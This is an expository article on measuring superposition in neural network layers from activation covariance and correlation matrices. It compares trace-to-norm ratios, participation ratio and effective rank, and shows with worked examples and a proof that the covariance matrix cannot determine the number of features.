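# Measuring superposition from activation correlation matrices

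## Features, superposition and the activation covariance matrix

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector h in an m-dimensional space. Running a dataset through the network produces one such vector for each input or, in a language model, for each token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, treat these vectors as representing features, which are properties of the input such as text being in French or a picture containing a wheel.

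In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is one explanation for why single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, and it means that the number of neurons in a layer is not the number of features. Other ways of counting features take much more computation than calculating the covariance matrix of the activations. Several scores (trace-to-norm ratios, the participation ratio, effective rank and the mean squared correlation) each reduce this matrix to a single number. The question is whether any of them tracks the number of features per dimension.

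### The linear feature model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the picture its usual form. Suppose an input has d features with values f_1, …, f_d, and suppose each feature i has its own direction in activation space, a vector w_i with m entries. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d = Wf

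Here W is the m × d matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Only this last step is linear, and the values f_i can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the pixels or words.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, as a property that people can understand, or as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind but said they were not attached to it. Any count of features per dimension is therefore also vague, because d depends on the definition.

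The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that real networks follow this model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) states it as an approximation: for inputs from the data, h is close to a weighted sum of fixed directions, with interpretable properties of the input as the weights. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) mentions cases that fit badly, such as quantities that vary along curved surfaces in activation space and concepts that take up several dimensions. How common these cases are is an open question.

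The simplest way to get f_i back out of h is to take the dot product with w_i:

w_i·h = |w_i|² f_i + (sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j) f_j)

The first term is the signal, and the rest are interference. Whenever feature j is active and its direction overlaps with w_i, the reading for feature i includes some of feature j. An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular nonzero directions, so if d exceeds m and no feature direction is zero, some of them must overlap.

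### The toy autoencoder

To find out whether training would ever produce such a code, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network that could. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. The inputs are the feature values themselves. Each f_i is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so a high S means sparse features. The narrow layer computes h = Wf, with m smaller than d. The decoder applies the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias vector b and passes the result through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

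f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature. Since the experimenters chose the features, they can inspect the columns of W afterwards to see whether and how the model represents each one.

A network trained to represent five dense features of unequal importance in two dimensions keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

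Without the ReLU none of this happens. For the linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result and write the loss, roughly, as

(sum over i of I_i (1 − |w_i|²)²) + (sum over i ≠ j of I_j (w_i·w_j)²)

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second penalizes squared overlap, and this penalty is always large enough that representing more than m features does not lower the total loss. The ReLU changes this. If only feature i is active, a negative overlap pushes the estimate of feature j below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Sparse features are mostly active alone, so most of the interference disappears. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same autoencoder and counts represented features based on the lengths of the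 weight vectors.

### Two conditions for superposition

Overlap alone makes a poor definition, because directions can overlap so badly that the feature values are lost. Prieto and colleagues therefore require two things, and Shi and colleagues adopt their definition. Fix a tolerance ε. A set F of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in F has a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature in F, and
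2. a single decoder recovers every feature in F from h with a recovery score of at least 1 − ε.

The recovery score of feature i is the R² of regression, 1 − E[(f_i − f̂_i)²] / Var[f_i]. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always predicting the mean.

Two features in one dimension illustrate the second condition. Let f_1 and f_2 each equal 1 with probability p, independently, and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues work through the code W = [1, −1], which gives h = f_1 − f_2. A decoder that returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature then has a recovery score of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 at p = 0.01, whereas the best linear decoder scores 0.5 at every p.

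Changing one sign gives W = [1, 1], so the activation is h = f_1 + f_2, and a decoder can't tell which feature is active when h = 1. This case has probability 2p(1 − p) and leaves f_1 with a variance of 1/4, so the expected squared error is at least p(1 − p)/2. That is half of Var[f_1] = p(1 − p), so no decoder can explain more than half the variance of f_1, however rare the features are. The two codes have the same number of features and the same squared overlap, but for a tolerance below one half and small enough p, only the first is in superposition.

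Shi and colleagues quantify the definition with the packing degree. For a given tolerance, feature distribution and class of decoders, it is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by m. For W = [1, −1] with rare features and a ReLU decoder, the packing degree is 2. It is 0 if only linear decoders are allowed and the tolerance is below one half. The ratio d/m, by contrast, counts directions whether or not any decoder can recover the values along them.

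The definition also counts two features at 60° to each other in a plane as being in superposition, with a packing degree of 1, because they overlap and inverting W recovers both exactly. The more familiar claim, that a layer holds more features than dimensions, corresponds to a packing degree above 1. Elhage and colleagues instead used a geometric criterion, that WᵀW is not invertible. This excludes the 60° pair but includes W = [1, 1], which gives both features the same direction, so they can't be told apart.

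A linear decoder can recover all d features even when d exceeds m, if the features are so correlated that their covariance matrix has rank m or less. Such data vary in at most m independent ways, so whether to count d features or m is partly a matter of taste. Prieto and colleagues use "linear superposition" for features that a linear decoder can recover to the required tolerance, and "non-linear superposition" for those that need a stronger decoder.

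Polysemanticity is something else again, although the two terms often get mixed up. It is a property of neurons: a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Suppose two features lie along the two neuron axes, so that h_1 = f_1 and h_2 = f_2, and rotate the whole arrangement by 45°. The activations become

h_1 = (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and h_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/√2

Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both features. The first condition fails, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use the same example to make this point. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron in a layer can help represent every input even when the layer has no more features than dimensions.

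An activation function that acts on each neuron separately distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and favors aligning features with them during training. Nothing in a transformer's architecture does this in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Rotating the activations leaves every dot product w_i·w_j unchanged, so a first requirement for a superposition score is that it should not change under rotation.

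### The covariance matrix and its summaries

For a trained language model nobody has W. What one can observe is the cloud of activation vectors. If μ is its mean, the covariance matrix is

Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ]

The covariance matrix Σ is an m by m table whose entry Σ_ab, in row a and column b, is the covariance of neurons a and b. It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise above their means together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The diagonal holds the variance of each neuron. Dividing every entry by the standard deviations of its two neurons gives the correlation matrix R, with R_ab = Σ_ab / √(Σ_aa Σ_bb). R has ones on the diagonal and values between −1 and 1 everywhere else.

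The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the total variance of the layer. The Frobenius norm, ‖Σ‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so covariances between neurons also contribute to it. The eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes, which are perpendicular directions with no correlation between them. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares.

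For example, in a layer of two neurons that each have variance 2, the trace of the covariance matrix is 4 whatever the covariance between them. If the covariance is 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the squared Frobenius norm is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, the same as 3² + 1². If the covariance is 0, the eigenvalues are both 2 and the squared norm is 8. If the covariance is 2, the neurons are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the squared norm is 16. Trace-to-norm scores rely on the fact that, for a fixed trace, the norm is smallest when the variance is spread evenly over all dimensions and largest when it all lies in one direction.

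The linear model connects Σ to the feature directions. If Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the feature values, then h = Wf gives Σ = W Σ_f Wᵀ. For uncorrelated features that share a variance σ² this becomes

Σ = σ² WWᵀ

The m by m matrix WWᵀ is called the frame operator. Its d by d counterpart WᵀW is the Gram matrix, whose entries are the dot products w_i·w_j, so it lists every overlap between features. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and hence the same trace and Frobenius norm. Because of this identity, overlaps between features affect neuron statistics that we can compute with access to the model, even though we cannot observe the overlaps directly.

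### The least possible overlap, and the pentagon

How much overlap must d directions in m dimensions have? For directions of unit length, with d larger than m, frame theory (the mathematics of sets of vectors with more members than dimensions) has an exact answer. Add up (w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. The total is at least

d(d − m)/m

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which sum to d because the matrix has d ones on its diagonal. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least d²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the off-diagonal entries. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) uses this eigenvalue argument, and *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the same result for both real and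 complex vectors. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof by expanding the inequality ‖WWᵀ − (d/m)I‖_F² ≥ 0, where I is the identity matrix. This proof also shows that the total reaches its minimum exactly when WWᵀ = (d/m)I. A set of directions with this property is called a unit-norm tight frame and covers every dimension evenly.

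The theorem in their title, which Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003, is that the total squared overlap also has no false minima. If no small movement of the unit vectors can lower it, the arrangement is already a tight frame. But many arrangements are tight frames, and the bound has no bearing on recovery. The earlier one-dimensional codes [1, −1] and [1, 1] both have a total squared overlap of 2, the minimum for d = 2 and m = 1.

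For example, five unit directions spaced 72° apart in a plane form a regular pentagon, with d = 5 and m = 2. Each direction has two neighbours at 72°, with a dot product of 0.309, and two at 144°, with a dot product of −0.809. The squared dot products sum to 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 1.5 for each feature and 7.5 for all five. The lower bound on this total is also 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so the pentagon is a tight frame, with WWᵀ = 2.5 I. Its largest absolute overlap is 0.809, which is above Welch's lower bound of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) ≈ 0.612.

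The packing degree equals the ratio d/m, 2.5, only if all five features are recoverable, which they are when they are rare enough. When a single feature is active, h lies on one of five rays from the origin, and its position determines which feature is active and how strongly. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p, its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1, and the decoder returns all zeros whenever h lies off the rays. Errors then occur only when two or more features are active together, and the recovery score of each feature is 1 − (1 − (1 − p)⁴)/(1 − 3p/4), which is 0.96 at p = 0.01. With a tolerance of 5% and no restriction on the decoder, the pentagon therefore holds 2.5 recoverable features per dimension.

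The toy autoencoder's decoder is cruder than this because a ReLU alone lets the positive overlap of 0.309 through to the two nearest neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and found a regular pentagon. Its corners sit slightly off the unit circle because the network learns a small negative bias that cuts off the leakage and adjusts the lengths of its vectors to compensate. The exact unit pentagon is a simplified version of that solution.

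### The appeal of a covariance score

In the toy model all of this is visible in W. In a real network the usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) has to extract features with such a dictionary before it can measure superposition in a real network. Training these dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues collect published figures of 500 million tokens to train one dictionary for one site in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for an open suite of more than 400 dictionaries. The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary in advance, so the number of directions found depends partly on that choice.

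Computing the covariance matrix Σ requires no second network, sparsity penalty or random seed. One pass over the data gives the averages of h and hhᵀ, and subtracting μμᵀ from the second average gives Σ. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and one more pass through them gives its trace and Frobenius norm. Elhage and colleagues opened their list of unsolved problems in 2022 with the question "Is there a statistical test for catching superposition?", and a test based on a score computed from Σ would take very little computation. One concern is that Σ is an m by m matrix whatever the value of d, so any information about the number of features has to come from its entries.

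## Trace-to-norm ratios and related measures: formulas and intended meaning

Consider a layer of three neurons in which each neuron has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1. The covariance matrix Σ has 2s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. The eigenvalue 4 is the variance along the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, in which all three neurons rise and fall together. All three eigenvalues are positive, so the matrix has rank 3, but two-thirds of the variance lies along a single direction. One could reasonably say that the activations have fewer than three effective dimensions, and the scores below give different values for that number.

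| Score | Formula | Range | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace / Frobenius norm | tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F | 1 to √m | 6/√18 ≈ 1.41 |
| Trace / largest eigenvalue | tr Σ / λ_max | 1 to m | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Participation ratio (PR) | (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) | 1 to m | 36/18 = 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−sum of p_i log p_i), with p_i = λ_i / tr Σ | 1 to m | 2.38 |
| Mean squared correlation | average of R_ab² over all pairs a ≠ b | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |

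The p_i are the shares of the total variance along each principal axis, here 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every score except the mean squared correlation equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and reaches its maximum when the variance is the same in every direction. The mean squared correlation instead increases with correlation, from 0 when no two neurons are correlated to 1 when every pair is perfectly correlated.

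### The trace-to-Frobenius ratio and its square

The ratio tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F lies between 1 and √m, where m is the number of eigenvalues of Σ. These eigenvalues are variances, so none is negative. Squaring the trace gives ‖Σ‖_F², the sum of the squared eigenvalues, plus products of different eigenvalues. Those products can't be negative either, so (tr Σ)² ≥ ‖Σ‖_F², with equality when only one eigenvalue is nonzero. The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (tr Σ)² ≤ m‖Σ‖_F², with equality when all the eigenvalues are the same.

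Squaring the trace-to-norm ratio gives the participation ratio, which ranks layers in the same order but is easier to interpret. If D eigenvalues equal λ and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is (Dλ)²/(Dλ²) = D, while the unsquared ratio is √D. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the participation ratio can therefore reach 4,096, compared with 64 for the unsquared ratio.

In real spectra, the eigenvalues usually tail off gradually rather than drop abruptly to zero. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, work out the case in which the eigenvalues decay exponentially, with the k-th proportional to e^(−k/D). When D is large but still much smaller than m, the participation ratio is about 2D, and the first 2D principal axes hold about 86% of the variance. For several other typical spectra, they put this share between 80%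 and 90%. So the participation ratio is closer to the number of directions needed to account for most of the variance than to the number of directions with any variance.

It can also be computed without finding any eigenvalues, because the trace and the Frobenius norm are simple functions of the matrix entries:

PR(Σ) = (sum over a of Σ_aa)² / (sum over a of Σ_aa² + sum over a ≠ b of Σ_ab²)

Gao and colleagues preferred the participation ratio to the more common practice of counting how many principal components explain a chosen percentage of the variance, mainly because its numerator and denominator are both quadratic in the entries of the covariance matrix, while eigenvalues are complicated functions of those entries. For a fixed total variance, covariance between neurons and inequality in their variances both lower the ratio. For example, two neurons with variances 9 and 1 have a participation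 ratio of 100/82, or about 1.22, even though they are uncorrelated.

### Other choices of norm

"Trace over norm" is ambiguous unless the norm is specified, and the nuclear norm, though a natural choice, makes the score useless. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Σ has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is the trace. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 for every layer of every network.

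Using the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, gives the ratio tr Σ / λ_max. This ratio ranges from 1 to m, but it depends on the smaller eigenvalues only through their total. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, credits the index to a 2009 proposal by Kirkpatrick and advises against using it. In one example, he compares two sets of eigenvalues for four variables, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2, 1, 1, 0. The ratio is 2 for both, even though the variance extends to a third direction in the second set, while the participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.67.

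### Effective rank

Some problems in signal processing require finding the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient descent can't minimize it. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli proposed a continuous substitute in *The Effective Rank*. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the results as probabilities, calculate the Shannon entropy and take its exponential. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is log k and the effective rank is k. Otherwise, the effective rank is lower than the true rank.

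Their example is a 4 × 4 correlation matrix in which each row is the previous row shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Neighbouring variables have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 towards 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. At ρ = 0.5 the eigenvalues are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an effective rank of 3.08 and a participation ratio of 2.56.

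Roy and Vetterli also interpret the effective rank in terms of compression, using a 1960 theorem by Campbell. Suppose N independent vectors, each with m coordinates, have mean zero and covariance Σ. Taking one coordinate from each vector and multiplying them gives m^N possible products. Expanding these products along the principal axes gives m^N coefficients, most of which become negligible as N grows. The number of coefficients needed to make the relative error vanish grows roughly like the effective rank raised to the power N, so the effective rank is the number of significant dimensions each vector contributes on average.

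The formula gives the same effective rank from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix as from its singular values, but the result depends heavily on whether the input is the covariance matrix or the table of activations used to compute it. After subtracting each neuron's mean, the singular values of the table are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ. In the three-neuron example their ratio is 2 : 1 : 1, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the effective rank is 2.83 instead of 2.38. Taking square roots evens out the shares, so the effective rank of the activation table is never lower than that of Σ.

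The term "effective rank" is also ambiguous. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) uses it for the participation ratio of squared singular values. Del Giudice found that different groups had independently arrived at the entropy version and called it "information dimension", "effective rank" or "effective dimensionality". Readers comparing values from two papers therefore have to check the formulas.

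### Why the scores come in a fixed order

In the example, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, the participation ratio is 2 and the effective rank is 2.38. This order holds for every covariance matrix because each measure is the reciprocal of a kind of average of the variance shares p_i.

Weight each share by itself, which is possible because the shares add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is the sum of p_i², and its reciprocal is the participation ratio. The weighted geometric mean is the product of the terms p_i^(p_i), and its reciprocal is the effective rank. The reciprocal of the largest share is tr Σ / λ_max. A geometric mean is never greater than the corresponding arithmetic mean, and no mean is greater than the largest value, so taking reciprocals gives

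tr Σ / λ_max ≤ PR ≤ effective rank ≤ rank

For the shares 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the share-weighted geometric mean is 0.42, the share-weighted arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.67. All the scores in the chain agree exactly when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The trace-to-Frobenius ratio falls at the low end partly because ‖Σ‖_F is at least λ_max, but mostly because the ratio is the square root of the participation ratio.

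Del Giudice gets the same ordering from Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with an adjustable order q:

H_q = log(sum of p_i^q) / (1 − q)

The exponential of H_q is the effective rank in the limit q → 1, the participation ratio at q = 2, and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue as q goes to infinity. A higher q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, so a few dominant directions lower the score more.

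The choice of measure can matter a lot on real data. Del Giudice analyzed 30 personality traits using questionnaire answers from 617,180 people in the United States. From a single correlation matrix, he obtained an effective rank of 17.47, a participation ratio of 10.78, and 4.44 for the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. These values summarize the same uneven spectrum in different ways, and none is a correct number of dimensions that the others approximate. The largest is nearly four times the smallest, and calling any one of them "the dimensionality" hides that difference.

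### On a correlation matrix, the ratio is the mean squared correlation

All of these formulas work on the correlation matrix R as well. In that case the trace is no longer informative: R has m ones on its diagonal, so tr R = m whatever the activations are. Everything that varies is in the norm. Write s for the mean squared correlation. R has m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, so

‖R‖_F² = m + m(m − 1)s

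PR(R) = m² / (m + m(m − 1)s) = m / (1 + (m − 1)s)

The three-neuron example has s = 0.25, which gives 3/1.5 = 2. This equals the participation ratio of Σ because the three neurons have equal variances. For the two uncorrelated neurons with variances 9 and 1, the participation ratio is 2 for the correlation matrix and 1.22 for the covariance matrix.

The formula can also be solved for the mean squared correlation, giving s = (m/PR(R) − 1)/(m − 1). For a given number of neurons, then, the participation ratio of R, the trace-to-Frobenius ratio of R and the mean squared correlation each determine the other two, so reporting two of them as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice. In the personality data, a participation ratio of 10.78 means that s is about 0.061, equivalent to a typical correlation of 0.25, positive or negative.

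Del Giudice reviews a fourth scale, an index that Cheverud proposed in 2001 for correcting multiple significance tests. It subtracts the variance of the eigenvalues from m. The eigenvalues of R have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + (m − 1)s, so their variance is (m − 1)s and the index equals m − (m − 1)s. The index falls linearly as s rises, whereas the participation ratio drops steeply at first. For the personality data, Del Giudice reports an index of 28.22 and a participation ratio of 10.78, both of which follow from s = 0.061. He considers Cheverud's index a systematic overestimate.

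Effective rank contains information that the participation ratio of R does not. Suppose one layer of three neurons has pairwise correlations of 0.5, and a second has one correlation of 0.866 and two of zero. Both layers have a mean squared correlation of 0.25 and a participation ratio of 2, but the effective rank is 2.38 in the first and 2.23 in the second. The mean absolute correlation also differs, at 0.5 and 0.29. A score built from absolute correlations therefore measures something different from the participation ratio, as does the plain average, in which positive and negative correlations cancel.

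In a wide layer, the factor (m − 1) makes the participation ratio very sensitive to weak correlations. It falls to half its maximum when s = 1/(m − 1). For 4,096 neurons, that is a typical correlation of 0.016, which is too weak to see in a plot of two neurons and which sampling noise alone can produce in a small dataset. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, note more generally that correlations too small to matter for any one pair can still control the dimension of a large network's activity. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, study model networks in which covariances between neurons shrink like 1/√m as the network grows. Squared covariances then shrink like 1/m while the number of partners for each neuron grows like m, so the two effects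 balance and the participation ratio settles at a fixed fraction of m. For this reason, Clark and colleagues divide the score by the number of neurons, so it ranges from 1/m to 1.

### What the scores were built to measure

None of this work was about superposition. Balduzzi traces the participation ratio to a 1970 condensed matter physics paper by Bell and Dean. Gao and colleagues describe its use in statistical mechanics to count the active degrees of freedom of a fluctuating system, and they used it to study why recordings from hundreds of neurons so often vary in only a handful of dimensions.

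Gao and colleagues used recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching for eight targets. The average activity of 109 neurons in one monkey had a participation ratio of 7.1, and that of 42 neurons in the other had a participation ratio of 4.6. They proved that the participation ratio can't exceed a quantity they call neural task complexity. Roughly, this is the range of conditions in the task (here the duration of a reach and the circle of possible angles) divided by how far the conditions have to change before the pattern of activity changes appreciably. This limit was 10.5 for the first monkey and 8.6 for the second. When they looked at one angle or one moment at a time, discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons hardly changed the participation ratio.

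They concluded that the low dimension mostly reflected a simple task and smooth neural responses, and was not evidence of a simple circuit. The same caution applies to artificial networks. A covariance score describes the activations that a particular dataset produces, so a narrow dataset can keep the score low no matter how many features the network can represent.

The scores are also unaffected by scale. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the trace and the norm of Σ by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. This mattered when Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how varied language models' writing is in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics and converted them to vectors with an embedding model. The metaphors about time were among the least diverse by total variance, since most of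 them compared time to a river. But they were among the most diverse by effective rank and participation ratio, because the little variation they had was spread over many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these two scores measure how many directions the vectors vary in, not how tightly they cluster, and left them out when ranking topics by concentration.

The argument linking these scores to superposition uses tight frames, which are the arrangements of feature vectors with the least total squared overlap. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a tight frame makes Σ a multiple of the identity. The participation ratio is then m and the trace-to-Frobenius ratio is √m, the highest values possible. By this argument, a high ratio is meant to indicate that a layer's features are arranged efficiently and use every dimension.

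One can also argue the opposite, that more similarity between neurons means more superposition, because overlapping features make neurons respond alike. *Superposition through Active Learning lens* (2024) interprets cosine similarities between neurons' representations this way, treating a high average with little spread as more superposition.

The published measure most similar to the scores in the table is the superposition index in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). It divides the number of feature vectors by the effective rank of the matrix that has those vectors as rows. A value of 1 means that there are as many independent directions as features, and a value above 1 means that features share directions. With 10 features and an effective rank of 4, the index is 2.5 features per effective dimension. This is much closer to a measure of packing than effective rank alone, but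 only because the researcher has already identified and counted the features. The covariance matrix of a layer's activations does not give the number of features.

A search of preprints found no paper that proposes tr Σ / ‖Σ‖_F under that name as a measure of superposition, but the search did not cover forum posts or theses. The ratio is best treated as a candidate measure with no established interpretation and judged by how it behaves when the number of features changes.

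## What the covariance matrix can and cannot say about the number of features

The linear model h = Wf gives Σ = W Σ_f Wᵀ because W is the same for every input and comes out of the average over the data. For uncorrelated features that share a variance σ², this reduces to a sum with one term for each feature:

Σ = σ²WWᵀ = σ²(w_1w_1ᵀ + w_2w_2ᵀ + … + w_dw_dᵀ)

This is about the easiest case for a covariance score, since correlated features would add more terms to Σ. Even here, Σ does not determine the sign of a feature's direction, because replacing w_i with −w_i leaves w_iw_iᵀ unchanged. For example, the one-neuron codes [1, −1] and [1, 1] both give the neuron a variance of 2σ², but a decoder can recover two rare binary features only from the first code.

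### The participation ratio and total interference

Suppose every feature direction has unit length, and write T for the total squared overlap, the sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Each feature adds σ² to the trace, so tr Σ = σ²d. The squared Frobenius norm of WWᵀ equals that of the Gram matrix, which is d + T, so ‖Σ‖_F² = σ⁴(d + T). Dividing the squared trace by the squared norm cancels σ and leaves

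PR = d² / (d + T)

Solving for the overlap gives T = d²/PR − d, so someone who knew d could compute the total interference from the activations without knowing W.

T also measures decoding error. Suppose a decoder estimates each feature's deviation from its mean by taking the dot product with that feature's direction. Shi and colleagues show that the expected squared error, summed over all features, is then σ²T. For the pentagon this is 7.5σ², or 1.5σ² per feature, which is worse than always guessing the mean. The best linear decoder has a total error of σ²(d − m) = 3σ². A nonlinear decoder can do far better than either when the features are rare, so a large T does not mean that the features cannot be recovered.

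When T is at its minimum of d(d − m)/m, the directions form a tight frame and the participation ratio reaches its maximum of m. When the directions are perpendicular, T = 0 and the participation ratio is exactly d. The participation ratio therefore counts features correctly when none of them overlap, but it cannot exceed m, so it undercounts when there are more features than dimensions.

Without d, a change in the participation ratio is hard to interpret. Two unit directions 60° apart in a plane have T = 0.5 and a participation ratio of 4/2.5 = 1.6. Adding a third, so that the three lie along lines 60° apart, raises T to 1.5 and the ratio to 2. But adding a duplicate of one direction to a perpendicular pair raises T from 0 to 2 and lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.8. The number of features and the interference increased in both cases, but the ratio rose in the first and fell in the second, so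 the examples support opposite views on whether a high or a low ratio indicates superposition.

### Any covariance matrix fits any large enough number of features

Three codes in a plane show how much the score can miss.

| Code (m = 2, unit directions) | d | T | WWᵀ | PR | d/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 0 | I | 4/2 = 2 | 1 |
| Three directions at 120° | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 I | 9/4.5 = 2 | 1.5 |
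| Regular pentagon | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 I | 25/12.5 = 2 | 2.5 |

In all three, the two neurons have equal variances and no correlation, so the correlation matrix is the identity, with a trace-to-Frobenius ratio of √2, an effective rank of 2 and a mean squared correlation of 0. A regular polygon with 100 corners would give the same values.

The codes still differ in superposition. The perpendicular pair has none. For the three directions at 120°, Shi and colleagues consider non-negative features and the decoder ReLU(Wᵀh). If one feature is active with strength t, its own reading is t and the other two are −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h = 0, which no decoder can distinguish from an input with no active features. This almost never happens when the features are rarely active, and the layer then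 holds 1.5 recoverable features per dimension.

One might suspect that these examples work only because they are so symmetrical. A short proof rules that out. Let Σ be any covariance matrix for m neurons, and let d be any whole number of at least m. Write Σ^(1/2) for the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ; it has the same principal axes, with the square roots of the eigenvalues. Choose an m × d matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have unit length, so that QQᵀ = I. Such a matrix exists whenever d ≥ m. Now take W = Σ^(1/2)Q and give it uncorrelated features of variance 1. The covariance matrix of the activations is

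WWᵀ = Σ^(1/2) QQᵀ Σ^(1/2) = Σ

The number d has dropped out, so even a perfect measurement of Σ could not rule out any number of features from m upwards. Statisticians call a quantity like d non-identifiable.

The columns of this W generally have different lengths, so perhaps insisting on equal lengths would pin d down. It doesn't. Take a column a whose squared length is above the average and a column b whose squared length is below it, and replace them with

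a cos θ + b sin θ and −a sin θ + b cos θ

This leaves aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and therefore Σ, unchanged for every angle θ. As θ goes from 0° to 90°, the squared length of the new first column moves continuously from |a|² to |b|², so at some angle it equals the average. Fixing that column and repeating the step with the others makes all the columns equally long after at most d − 1 rounds. So for every d ≥ m, every covariance matrix is compatible with d equally long directions carrying features of equal variance.

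The rank of Σ is a lower bound on the number of features, d, because d directions span at most d dimensions. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because the construction works for any d greater than or equal to the rank. If Σ has full rank, we can conclude only that there are at least m features.

Σ also doesn't determine whether a decoder can recover the features. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) construct a code by placing k copies of the same orthonormal basis side by side. The code is a tight frame, since WWᵀ = kI, but k features share each direction, and no decoder can tell which of them is active.

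Extra assumptions about W can make d identifiable again. The most natural is that the directions are random. Shi and colleagues describe one theory of how a language model's loss depends on its width that assumes roughly this. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so T is about d(d − 1)/m, and the formula for the participation ratio becomes

PR ≈ dm / (m + d − 1)

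The participation ratio (PR) rises with the number of features, d. In a wide layer with m dimensions, it is about half of m when d = m, 80% of m when d = 4m and 91% of m when d = 10m. Solving for d gives d ≈ PR(m − 1)/(m − PR).

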